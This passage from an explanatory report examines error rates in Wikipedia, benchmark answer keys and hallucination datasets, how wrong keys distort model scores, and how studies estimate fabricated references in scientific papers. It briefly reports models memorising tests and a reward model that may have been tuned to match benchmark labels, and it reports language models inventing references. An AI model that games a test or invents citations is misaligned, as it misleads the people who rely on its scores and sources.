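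An earlier dataset seems to give a much worse result. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, found that the cited pages fully supported only 33.0% of 349 Wikipedia sentences, partly supported 54.7% and didn't support 12.3%. But they wanted a difficult test for computer programs, so they had first removed sentences that a simpler program judged to be supported, as well as sentences with only one claim or more than six. They kept only 16.3% of the original sentences. Even if every sentence they removed was fully supported, the share with at least one unsupported part would be

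0.163 × (54.7% + 12.3%) ≈ 11%.

So about 11% is a rough minimum for the original collection, and 67% is far too high.

### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Another way to find errors is to look for statements that can't both be true. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a system that does this. It takes a short factual statement from one article and searches the rest of Wikipedia for related passages and tables. If a name is ambiguous or a term is unfamiliar, it looks for more information and may search again. It then scores how likely the statement is to conflict with what it found, and a person checks the evidence.

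In one of the conflicts, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29. Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34.

Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them as potentially inconsistent, and people confirmed 23. The estimated share of facts that conflict with something else in Wikipedia is 23/700, or 3.3%. With 99% confidence, the margin of error is

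2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967 / 700) ≈ 1.7 percentage points,

which gives a range from 1.6% to 5.0%. For the whole encyclopedia, that is between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts. The margin only covers the luck of the draw. CLAIRE can also miss contradictions, so Semnani and colleagues present the estimate as a lower bound.

They also give figures by topic, including 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics, but it isn't clear what these are percentages of. All the topic figures they mention are well above 3.3%, so these figures don't seem to be shares of facts with a confirmed contradiction.

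The same method found conflicts in two test datasets based on Wikipedia. In AmbigQA, whose questions are supposed to have a single answer, 4.0% (±1.1 points) of the examples conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, 7.3% (±0.5 points) of the claims labelled as supported did. A model could therefore give an answer that appears in Wikipedia and still be marked wrong.

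### Why a contradiction rate is not an error rate

A contradiction shows that a statement may be wrong, but not which one. Suppose nine Wikipedia articles give the correct date for a battle and a tenth gives the wrong one. All ten statements conflict with at least one other, but only one is false. If every contradiction were like this, a contradiction rate of 3.3% would mean only 0.33% of facts were false and contradicted.

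Two statements that seem to conflict are sometimes both true. Semnani and colleagues sorted 331 inconsistent facts by type, and in 10.6% of them the conflict came from different definitions of the same term. Most of the others are more likely to involve a real mistake. Conflicts between numbers made up 54.7% of the total, and in nearly half of these the numbers differed by only one, often in a date.

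The true error rate can also be much higher than the contradiction rate. If only one article mentions the battle, or if all ten articles copied the wrong date from one book, nothing in Wikipedia will contradict the error. If 5% of the uncontradicted facts were false, those errors alone would make up 4.8% of all facts, more than the contradiction rate. This is a serious weakness for estimating inherited error, because a model is particularly likely to learn a falsehood that every document repeats.

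### Warning tags that models don't see

Wikipedia's editors put warning tags on contradictions they notice. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) collected about 1,200 articles with such tags in February 2024. They checked 261 tags and found that 130 were valid. From these they wrote 253 test items, each with a question, two conflicting passages and the two answers. In one item, the first passage says that three monks know the secret recipe for Chartreuse, and the second says two. About 36% of the conflicts take some reasoning to notice, such as subtracting the number of deaths on the *Lusitania* from the number of people on board.

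According to Hou and colleagues, developers typically remove the tags when they prepare Wikipedia for pretraining, but keep the text. The model is then trained on both numbers of monks without the editor's warning. Hou and colleagues state this as background and didn't measure how often it happens or test whether keeping the tags would help. *Believe It or Not* suggests that it might not help much, because models in its experiments absorbed false claims despite clear warnings.

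The tags would be a poor measure of error even if developers kept them. Half of the tags checked were invalid, and only 1,200 articles were tagged, while Semnani and colleagues estimate that there are tens of millions of contradictory facts.

### The missing audit of a pretraining corpus

The most direct approach would be to check every factual claim in random passages from a real pretraining corpus, but no published study appears to do this. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a corpus typically contains trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), which makes it impractical for people to filter and edit the text by hand. Developers instead use automatic filters, for example to select web pages that resemble a high-quality collection, but these filters can let through well-written falsehoods.

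People can estimate a corpus's error rate from a random sample, even if the corpus is too large to correct in full. If about 5% of claims are false, checking roughly 1,800 would be enough to measure the rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however large the corpus is. Semnani and colleagues' annotators took an average of 6.5 minutes per fact when CLAIRE had already collected the evidence. At that speed, one person could check 1,800 facts in about 200 hours. At half an hour each, the time Hou and colleagues needed for a typical tag, the work would take 900 hours. A large AI developer could afford either. The harder part is deciding which sentences are factual claims, when they were written and what the truth is.

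A language model could do some of the checking. Iwamoto and colleagues planted errors in newspaper text and asked GPT-5.4 to find them without looking anything up. It scored 52% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that were real. Newer models with web search would probably do better. But a model trained on similar text may have learned the errors that those texts share, and these are the most important ones for an audit to find.

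*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports the closest thing to a direct audit, a check of only 40 answers chosen at random from a set used to fine-tune an advice model. An AI judge found a clear error in 11 of them, or 27.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 43%. Including less certain errors raised the total to 16. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand, and the answers were synthetic, so the result is weak evidence about the text that people write on the web.

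The available rates can't be averaged into a single figure for a corpus, because they count different things:

| Type of text | Unit counted | Rate | What the rate omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American newspapers, survey published in 2005 | Stories with at least one factual error, according to a person cited | 48% of 3,287 | Number of statements per story; false claims by the people cited |
| Swiss newspapers, 2008 | Same | 60% of 504 | Same |
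| American newspapers, 2025, labelled human-written | Articles with at least one false or unfaithful claim | 5% of 100 | Errors that an outside reviewer can't detect |
| American newspapers, 2025, labelled AI-generated | Same | 41% of 100 | Same |
| Wikipedia science entries, 2005 | Errors per entry | 3.85 | Number of statements per entry |
| Wikipedia articles on ten costly medical conditions | Articles that differ significantly from the medical literature | 9 of 10 | Share of statements that are wrong |
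| Wikipedia biographies, 2025 | Claims without support in accessible cited sources | 26.5% | Whether the claims are true; books and paywalled sources |
| English Wikipedia, November 2024 | Facts that conflict with another statement in Wikipedia | At least 3.3% (sample of 700) | Which side is wrong; errors that nothing contradicts |
| Synthetic fine-tuning answers, 2025 | Answers with at least one clear error, according to an AI judge | 27.5% of 40 | Text written by people; mistakes by the judge |
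| A whole pretraining corpus | False factual claims | No published rate found | – |

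## Correcting a test score for mistakes in its answer key

Before estimating what share of a model's factual errors came from errors in its training text, we need to subtract the answers that a test marks wrong only because its answer key is mistaken. These hardly affect a weak model's score, but they can outnumber the real errors of a model that gets nearly everything right.

### The effect of wrong keys on a score

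Suppose each question on a test has exactly one right answer. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *h* the share of questions for which the key is wrong. Suppose also that the model is equally accurate whether or not the key is wrong. It can then match the key in two ways. It may answer correctly where the key is right, which happens on a share *a*(1 − *h*) of the questions. Or it may answer wrongly where the key is also wrong, and happen to give the same wrong answer. If *q* is the chance of this coincidence, the model's score *m* is

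*m* = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*hq*,

and solving for the true accuracy gives

*a* = (*m* − *hq*) / (1 − *h* − *hq*).

The value of *q* depends on the type of question. In a multiple-choice question with four options, three are wrong, so a random wrong answer matches a random wrong key about a third of the time. If the question asks for a birthday, such matches are rare and *q* is close to zero.

Take a key that is wrong on 5% of questions, a model with a true accuracy of 97%, and *q* = 0.3. The score is

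0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 92.2%.

The model appears to get 7.8% of the questions wrong but actually gets 3% wrong. Correct answers that the key marks wrong make up 0.97 × 0.05 = 4.85% of all questions, or about 62% of the answers marked wrong. If someone searched the corpus for the source of each answer marked wrong, most of the answers they investigated would be correct.

If the model's true accuracy were only 50%, about 5% of the answers marked wrong would be correct. *KLEAR* (2026) classifies 5,808 answers marked wrong on three tests and attributes a similarly low share, 342 (5.9%), to defective questions.

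The correction depends much more on *h* than on *q*. With a score of 92.2% and *h* = 5%, the true accuracy is about 97% whatever the value of *q*. If *h* is 3%, the true accuracy is 95.0%, and if *h* is 7%, it is 99.1%. So if the estimate of *h* is wrong by two percentage points, the model's real error rate could be 5% or 0.9% instead of 3%. Lin and colleagues assume that people would dispute 2–6% of the judgements in TruthfulQA, and acknowledge that this could explain very small differences between models' scores.

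A perfectly accurate model (*a* = 1) scores 1 − *h*, or 95% if 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. A model that reliably scores higher must be repeating some of the key's mistakes, which breaks the assumption that accuracy is independent of key errors. It may have seen the test and its key during training, or the model and the person who wrote the key may have learned the same falsehood from the same page.

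That second explanation is plausible for SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the test's 4,326 questions. If a Wikipedia article is wrong, the answer key may repeat the error, and a model that learned the error from the article would then be marked correct.

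### What researchers found when they rechecked the keys

Some wrong keys come from people who misread a source or miscalculated, and others come from software. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a mathematics problem whose worked solution gives 6, but the program that extracted the key took 12 from elsewhere in the solution. In another problem, two options give the correct answer, 200 mL, but the key accepts only one. One model chose the other in all 20 attempts and got no credit.

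A question could enter SimpleQA only if two people independently gave the same answer. Wei and colleagues then had a third person answer 1,000 questions chosen at random. A grading program marked 56 of these answers wrong. Of those, 15 were mistakes by the program and 13 were mistakes by the third person, such as giving only the year when the question asked for the month too. The other 28, or 2.8% of the total, came from real problems with the question or key. For example, one question asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a fair in Vancouver, and there were two correct years. The true rate of wrong keys could be higher than 2.8%, because the third person may have relied on the same mistaken web page as the first two.

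Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. At one stage they compared the sources for 1,218 questions and removed 145, or 11.9%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. This is much higher than 2.8%, partly because they counted more kinds of problem. They had also favoured difficult questions when choosing which to keep, and a question that every model is marked wrong on is more likely than most to have a wrong key.

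Haas and colleagues' scores show how a later change to a test can hide the effect of cleaning it. They used F1, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Removing the doubtful questions and accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised the F1 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4. They then dropped some questions that all the leading models got right, to keep the test difficult, and the score fell to 55.6. The model had scored 55.1 on the original SimpleQA, so comparing only the first and last scores would suggest that the faulty keys had hardly mattered.

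MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, and they estimate that 6.49% of the test's questions contain errors. Virology had the highest error rate, at 57%. In one virology question, the answer marked correct was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

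Only part of that 57% counts toward *h*. The key was wrong for about a third of the virology questions, and most of the other faulty questions were unclear or had several right answers. If the key had been wrong for all 57%, a perfect model would have scored 43%, but several models scored about 60%. Most of those models scored around 90% on the questions without faults.

In law and formal logic, some models scored at least as high on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the test. This is possible, but the evidence is weak, since a model can match the key on an unclear question without having seen it. For example, many of the law questions don't specify American law, but a model that applies it will often give the expected answer.

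### Humanity's Last Exam and other difficult tests

The most extensive recheck is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, often because the question relies on an unstated convention or because the experts disagreed.

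One of the corrected items was about where in the brain damage causes a complete palsy of the nerve that moves the eye. The key listed the reticular formation, but the right answer was the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

The 1,143 revisions don't mean that 46% of the keys were wrong, because some changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. We can estimate the share that does matter from the scores themselves. Zhai and colleagues summarise the overall gain as 7 to 10 percentage points, and the gain on questions with a corrected problem or answer as 30 to 40 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 33.4% to 43.3% overall and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the corrected questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the corrected questions make up

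9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 26%

of the text-only questions used for scoring. Four of the other six models in their table give the same figure, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%.

The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Experts made the final choice of each correction, but models helped propose them, which could have shifted the new answers towards those that models tend to give. The experts also rewrote some questions, and the clearer wording may have made them easier. Even so, GPT-5.2 still got more than half of the questions wrong after the corrections, so most of its errors on this test did not come from mistakes in the answer key.

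An independent check of some of the physics questions supports the conclusion that many keys are wrong. While preparing a different experiment, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 2026) closely reviewed 99 of these questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. They had selected the questions by format and by whether they required several steps of reasoning, not by whether models got them wrong. Because the sample is small, the true error rate for such questions could be anywhere from about 10% to 25%.

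A light check can miss most of the errors in a test. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it reported uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026 it announced, on its page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After human review, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives the total as 350 problems, so the 147 faulty ones made up 42% of the test.

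### How disagreement reveals a wrong key

Experts are expensive, so researchers often use models to decide which questions experts should check first. The simplest method is to find questions on which strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve models missed. One refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset. On another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the key's answer was to check the pulse. No clinician ruled on these questions, so the paper treats them as needing review rather than as proven mistakes in the key.

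Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more refined method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On an ordinary question, the chance of matching the key rises with ability. On a question with a wrong key, it falls, because weak models sometimes hit the key by luck while strong models give the correct answer and get no credit. The chance that a model with ability *θ* matches the key is

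*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*k*(*θ* − *b*)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that goes from 0 to 1, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *k* controls how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A very weak model matches the key with probability *c*, and a very strong one with probability *d*. Land and Bikel fit this formula to each question twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. If *d* = 0 fits the models' answers better, they flag the question and rank it by the difference in fit.

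They applied the method to nearly 21,000 questions from seven tests, using the answers of 114 models. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of the keys were wrong, excluding questions with no clear best answer. The method flagged 874 questions, and 81% of them had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the roughly 18,300 questions it didn't flag. So it found about 700 faulty questions and missed about 550.

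These figures rely on another model, GPT-5.4, to label keys as wrong, because 21,000 questions were too many to check by hand. If strong models make the same mistake on a question, GPT-5.4 may well make it too and label a correct key as wrong. Land and Bikel acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong key from a correct one when strong models give the same plausible wrong answer. The method also needs many models. With only seven, precision among the top 100 fell from 98% to 71%.

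For inherited errors, a more serious problem is that the method can't detect a mistake that all the models share with the answer key, just as CLAIRE can't detect one that all of Wikipedia repeats.

Reward models score other models' answers during training. In tests where a model has to choose the best of several answers, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels that the method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. Part of its high score therefore comes from matching wrong labels. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlaps with the tests, or tuned it until it did well on them. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the training data isn't public.

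Mistakes also spread from one test to another. Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in newer tests that reuse its questions. Two tests that give a model the same score may therefore share mistakes in their answer keys.

### Why checking only the failures overstates accuracy

If experts save time by checking only the answers marked wrong, their corrections can only raise a model's score, because they won't catch wrong answers that the key marked right.

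In the earlier example with 97% accuracy, this makes almost no difference, because the model matches a wrong key on fewer than one question in 2,000. It can make a large difference if the model and the key share mistakes. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 50 of them, and the model repeats the key's mistake on 30 of those:

| | Key right (950 questions) | Key wrong (50 questions) |
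|---|---|---|
| Marked right | 930 correct answers | 30 wrong answers |
| Marked wrong | 20 wrong answers | 20 correct answers |

The model scores 96%, but its true accuracy is 95%. An expert who checks only the 40 answers marked wrong will find that 20 are correct and raise the score to 98%, which makes the error rate appear to be 2% instead of 5%. The expert never sees the 30 wrong answers that the key marked correct. These are the errors most likely to be inherited from the training text, since the model and the author of the key made the same mistakes.

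The remedy is to check a random sample of the answers marked right as well. Suppose the expert checks 200 of the 960 and finds 6 that are wrong. At that rate, about 29 of the 960 are wrong, which lowers the estimate to 95.1%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 92% to 97%, but the estimate is no longer biased in one direction. The experts should work without seeing the key or the model's answer, and preferably use different sources from the people who wrote the key.

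The audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has this weakness. Physicists reviewed six physics tests, but in four of them they checked only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Across three of those four tests, 148 of the 152 cases were due to errors in the question, the key or the grading. One grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

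The fourth was the physics part of HLE. GPT-5.6-Sol's score there rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the removal of flawed questions, which left 116 of the original 202. But if the model had scored zero on all the removed questions, removing them would have raised its score to

47.3% × 202 / 116 ≈ 82%,

even if nothing had been wrong with them. The physicists had good reasons to reject the questions they did. Still, nobody looked for questions where the model had matched a wrong key, so 78.7% may be too high.

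The results for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter physics, are better evidence because Ansari and colleagues didn't limit that audit to questions the model had failed. After they repaired 29 questions and removed one, the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The original score clearly understated the model's ability by a large amount because of faulty questions and answer keys.

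Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect of this kind of selection using images. Researchers have independently relabelled all 50,000 pictures in a standard test set for image recognition, so it is possible to count the wrong labels both overall and among the pictures that models fail. Overall, 11.1% of the labels are wrong. Among the 3.8% of pictures that all 66 image classifiers got wrong, the rate is 61%. Guo relates the two rates as follows:

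wrong labels among failures = overall rate × (share of all wrong labels that are among the failures) / (share of pictures that are failures).

By Guo's figures, about 21% of all wrong labels are among the failures, so an audit of those pictures alone would miss the rest. Taking 61% as the rate of wrong labels in the whole set would overestimate that rate more than fivefold.

The same effect probably explains part of the high error rate in HLE's answer key. Guo lists HLE among the tests built from questions that the models of the time failed, and a model is very likely to fail a question whose key is wrong. An error rate from HLE therefore shouldn't be applied to an ordinary test.

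### Wrong labels in tests of hallucination

Researchers also use datasets with answer keys to test programs that detect hallucinations. Each example usually contains a source text, a statement, and a label that records whether the source supports the statement. If the label is wrong, a supported statement counts as a hallucination or an unsupported one counts as correct. The conflicts Semnani and colleagues found in FEVEROUS suggest that such labels need checking.

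*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used four language models to judge 160 examples from each of four such datasets. Whenever the models' combined verdict differed from the label, two of the researchers examined the example without seeing the verdict or the label. They found wrong labels in 6.2% to 21.2% of the examples, depending on the dataset. In one case, the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" had the label "inconsistent" even though the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

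With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. But GPT-4 was one of the four models used to choose which examples the researchers would check. If the models' answer matched a wrong label, the label stayed in place, so the measured gain may be too large. The accuracy of a smaller model, DeBERTa-v3, fell from 76% to 73%. Nahum and colleagues had trained it on uncorrected examples from the same datasets, so it had probably learned some of the labellers' mistakes, which the original labels counted as correct.

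In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) used models to pick out 344 examples with doubtful labels from a collection of 1,749 drawn from 14 datasets. People examined these 344 and found that 117 had wrong labels and 159 were too ambiguous to label. The models were clearly mistaken about only 68. Nobody checked the other 1,405 examples, so wrong labels make up at least 6.7% of the whole collection and ambiguous examples at least 9.1%.

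Most of the problems were with statements labelled as unsupported. After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the number of unsupported statements fell from 869 to 693, while supported ones rose from 872 to 897. The original labels had therefore made hallucinations look more common than they were.

Automatic checks of longer answers can have the same bias. VeriScore is a program that splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for evidence for each. In an audit of 300 claims, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares its verdicts with those of two people. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. If these rates held for an answer with 100 claims, 20 of them "unsupported" according to VeriScore, the corrected number would be

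20 × 0.65 + 80 × 0.03 ≈ 15.

Some of those 15 unsupported claims may still be true.

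## Telling invented references from ordinary citation mistakes

Statements about history or medicine can be hard to check, and the answer key itself may be wrong. References are simpler because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) argue that this makes references easier to audit than technical statements, which often take an expert to judge. Few authors could have used a language model to write a bibliography before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so older papers show how often references fail a check when AI wasn't used.

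A model can inherit a wrong year or a garbled title from a human bibliography, but a fabricated reference more often comes from the model itself. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. They couldn't match 50.3% of the 331,809 references to a real work, with individual models ranging from 14.2% to 94.9%. The unmatched share was 27.6% for references dated 2000 and 98.8% for those dated 2025, when the models had seen little or nothing from that year. When Xu and colleagues repeated a request, real references recurred much more often than invalid ones. This is consistent with guessing, since a model that had learned a fabricated reference from its corpus would be more likely to repeat it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

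### Four reasons why a checker can't find a work

A checking program searches a database of publications for a reference's title or an identifier such as a DOI. If it finds nothing, the reference is unmatched, and there are four common explanations.

A reference with the wrong title may be an ordinary mistake by the person citing it. Xu and colleagues found a 2021 paper that cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". The citation gives the right authors and conference, but the real title is much longer and quite different. Such errors can spread. Sixteen papers give the same wrong subtitle for AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, possibly because the "cite" button on the conference website OpenReview supplied it. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 researchers admitted copying reference entries without checking them.

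The work may be real but missing from the database. This often happens with workshop papers, theses and articles in languages other than English, especially if the citing author has translated the title.

A reference may look wrong because software damaged its text. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references with apparent author errors in computing education papers. In 229 cases, the published PDF was correct and only the publisher's database record was faulty. One record had turned "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar".

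Finally, a model may have invented the work. A 2025 NeurIPS paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Xu and colleagues found no record of the cited work, and the generic author names are typical of a language model.

An author can cite a work that doesn't exist without having used AI. A 2022 security paper, published before ChatGPT existed, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference, but the proceedings contain no such paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 paper that nobody published. An author could copy that entry in good faith.

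### Estimating invented references by subtraction

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. They measured how much the rate of unmatched references rose after ChatGPT appeared, without trying to decide which individual references were fabricated.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues left out references without a title, which were 18.2% of the total (*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*). A program then searched for each remaining title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It accepted small differences, such as three changed characters or a missing subtitle, and found 95.1% of the references.

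The language model GPT-4o-mini removed the remaining entries that didn't cite academic works, such as news articles, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. It then extracted the titles again, because the first program had sometimes mistaken a journal's name for a title, and a second search reduced the share to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar and accepted a work if it had its own record there or if at least three records cited or mentioned it. A single mention wasn't enough, because it could come from the paper that contained the fabricated reference.

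Some references still had no match, but that was also true before ChatGPT, and the rate had been fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated this rate as the normal level of human mistakes, gaps in the databases and damaged text. They then calculated

excess = unmatched rate in a given month − unmatched rate in November 2022,

adjusting for changes in which journals and conferences authors cite. They use "hallucinated citations" to mean this excess. The rates for August 2025 are percentages of references to academic works, not of papers:

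| Collection | Type of paper | Excess rate | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed papers in medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has the highest rate of fabricated references, but PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the total. Zhao and colleagues checked only a 10% sample of PubMed Central, about 280,000 references per month, so its count must be scaled up. To estimate the total for 2025, they fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts and extended it to December. This gave 146,932 fabricated references, which includes a forecast for the last four months.

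### Whether the baseline would have stayed constant

The estimate assumes that without language models the unmatched rate would have stayed at its November 2022 level. If it would have risen by 0.1 percentage points anyway, the excess would hardly change for SSRN, but it would fall by a quarter for arXiv, more than a third for PubMed Central and almost half for bioRxiv.

The age of the cited works could cause such a rise. Zhao and colleagues checked old and new references against the same databases. An obscure workshop paper cited in 2021 had years to enter a database or collect three mentions in Google Scholar before this check, but one from 2025 did not. Authors cite a lot of recent work, so the newest papers would have more unmatched references even if nobody had invented any. The formula adjusts for where a cited work appeared but not for how old it is.

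Other problems make the estimate too low. The search covers only titles, so it misses a fabricated reference that has a real title. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues also excluded references to journals that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This removes many real foreign-language journals, but it must also remove invented ones. And if better software has reduced authors' ordinary mistakes since 2022, the old baseline is now too high.

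There is good evidence that language models caused most of the rise. The rise appears in all four collections, even though their references came from different sources and different software processed them, and it remains when the researchers change the matching rules. Papers with stronger signs of AI-written text also have more unmatched references. Gaps in the databases wouldn't easily explain that, although fields that use a lot of AI may also cite newer work that the databases don't yet include.

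The most direct test was a search by hand. Eight students looked for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. If the subtraction is right, the share that are fabricated should be about

excess / (excess + baseline).

Zhao and colleagues report that the results were broadly consistent with this. For example, a baseline of 0.3% and an excess of 0.39% give an expected share of 57%. A sample of 100 measures such a share only to within about 10 percentage points, so the baseline could have drifted by about 0.07 points without the students noticing. The evidence for a sharp rise is therefore strong, but the exact rates are less certain, especially for bioRxiv.

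### How 17.0% became 0.14%

Subtraction cancels out any fault that affects old and new papers equally. Without a baseline, a researcher can go badly wrong, as happened in one smaller audit. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models were "phantoms" that led to no real work. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with others in the paper, İlter rechecked the data and withdrew the figure in a corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (İlter, 2026).

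The first audit extracted the references from PDF files. It got nothing from 16 of the 50 papers and 5,514 citations from the other 34, and it labelled 939 of those citations as phantoms. For the second audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the papers' LaTeX files, the source text for the PDFs. Of the 939 phantoms, 208 matched nothing in the bibliographies and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines. The other 731 matched actual references, and the new program found the cited work for 652 of them. None of the 731 turned out to be fabricated.

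Many of the false alarms occurred because the PDF software had joined a DOI to the word "URL" and the web address after it. The checking program looked up the whole string as one identifier, and the lookup failed. Of the 154 references flagged in the first audit as having invented identifiers, 116 had extra text of this kind and another 33 had lost part of the identifier.

İlter's second audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). The first audit had raised hundreds of false alarms and missed all 13, nine of which were in papers from which it had extracted nothing.

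The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because its formula treats each reference as independent even though 11 of the 13 were in two papers. Without the paper that contained seven of them, the rate would be about 0.07%. İlter also judged most of the doubtful references alone, without searching the web for each one. The result is clearly far below 17.0%, but it is too rough to contradict Zhao and colleagues' 0.39% for arXiv.

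### References that mix real and invented details

Nine of İlter's 13 fabricated references combine real and invented details. One cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with the correct arXiv identifier but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that checks only the identifier would accept it. In others, the title is so close to a real one that the difference looks like a typing mistake. Different authors are not a reliable sign of fabrication either. İlter's program found 67 references with a familiar title but different authors, and only four were fabricated.

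Denny and colleagues found the same mixture in computing education. Of the 30 fabricated references, 13 cited works that didn't exist, and 17 combined a real title with at least some invented authors. One credits a real 2023 paper on AI code generation to three prominent researchers who had nothing to do with it. This could count as a bibliographic error because the title belongs to an existing work, but Denny and colleagues call it a hallucination because the authorship is demonstrably made up. The choice matters a lot, since a title search like Zhao and colleagues' would probably accept all 17.

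### Comparing audits by paper and by reference

Percentages of papers sound much worse than percentages of references. If a share *r* of references are fabricated, and a paper has *n* references, then

share of papers with at least one = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*,

provided that the fabricated references are spread evenly. With 40 references per paper, a rate of 0.1% would affect 3.9% of papers. In practice they cluster, so fewer papers are affected. According to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), a single paper on urinary surgery had 18 fabricated references out of 30.

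| Audit | Papers with at least one | Share of references |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues, ACL conferences, 2024 | 20 of 7,236 (0.28%) | Not counted |
| Sakai and colleagues, ACL conferences, 2025 | 275 of 10,606 (2.59%) | Not counted |
| Xu and colleagues, AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 (untraceable works only) | 486 of 56,381 (0.86%) | 603 of 2.2 million (0.027%) |
| Denny and colleagues, computing education, 2021 to April 2026 | 14 of 5,225 (0.27%) | 30 of 113,588 (0.026%) |
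| İlter, surveys on language models, September 2025 to January 2026 | 4 of 50 (8%) | 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) |

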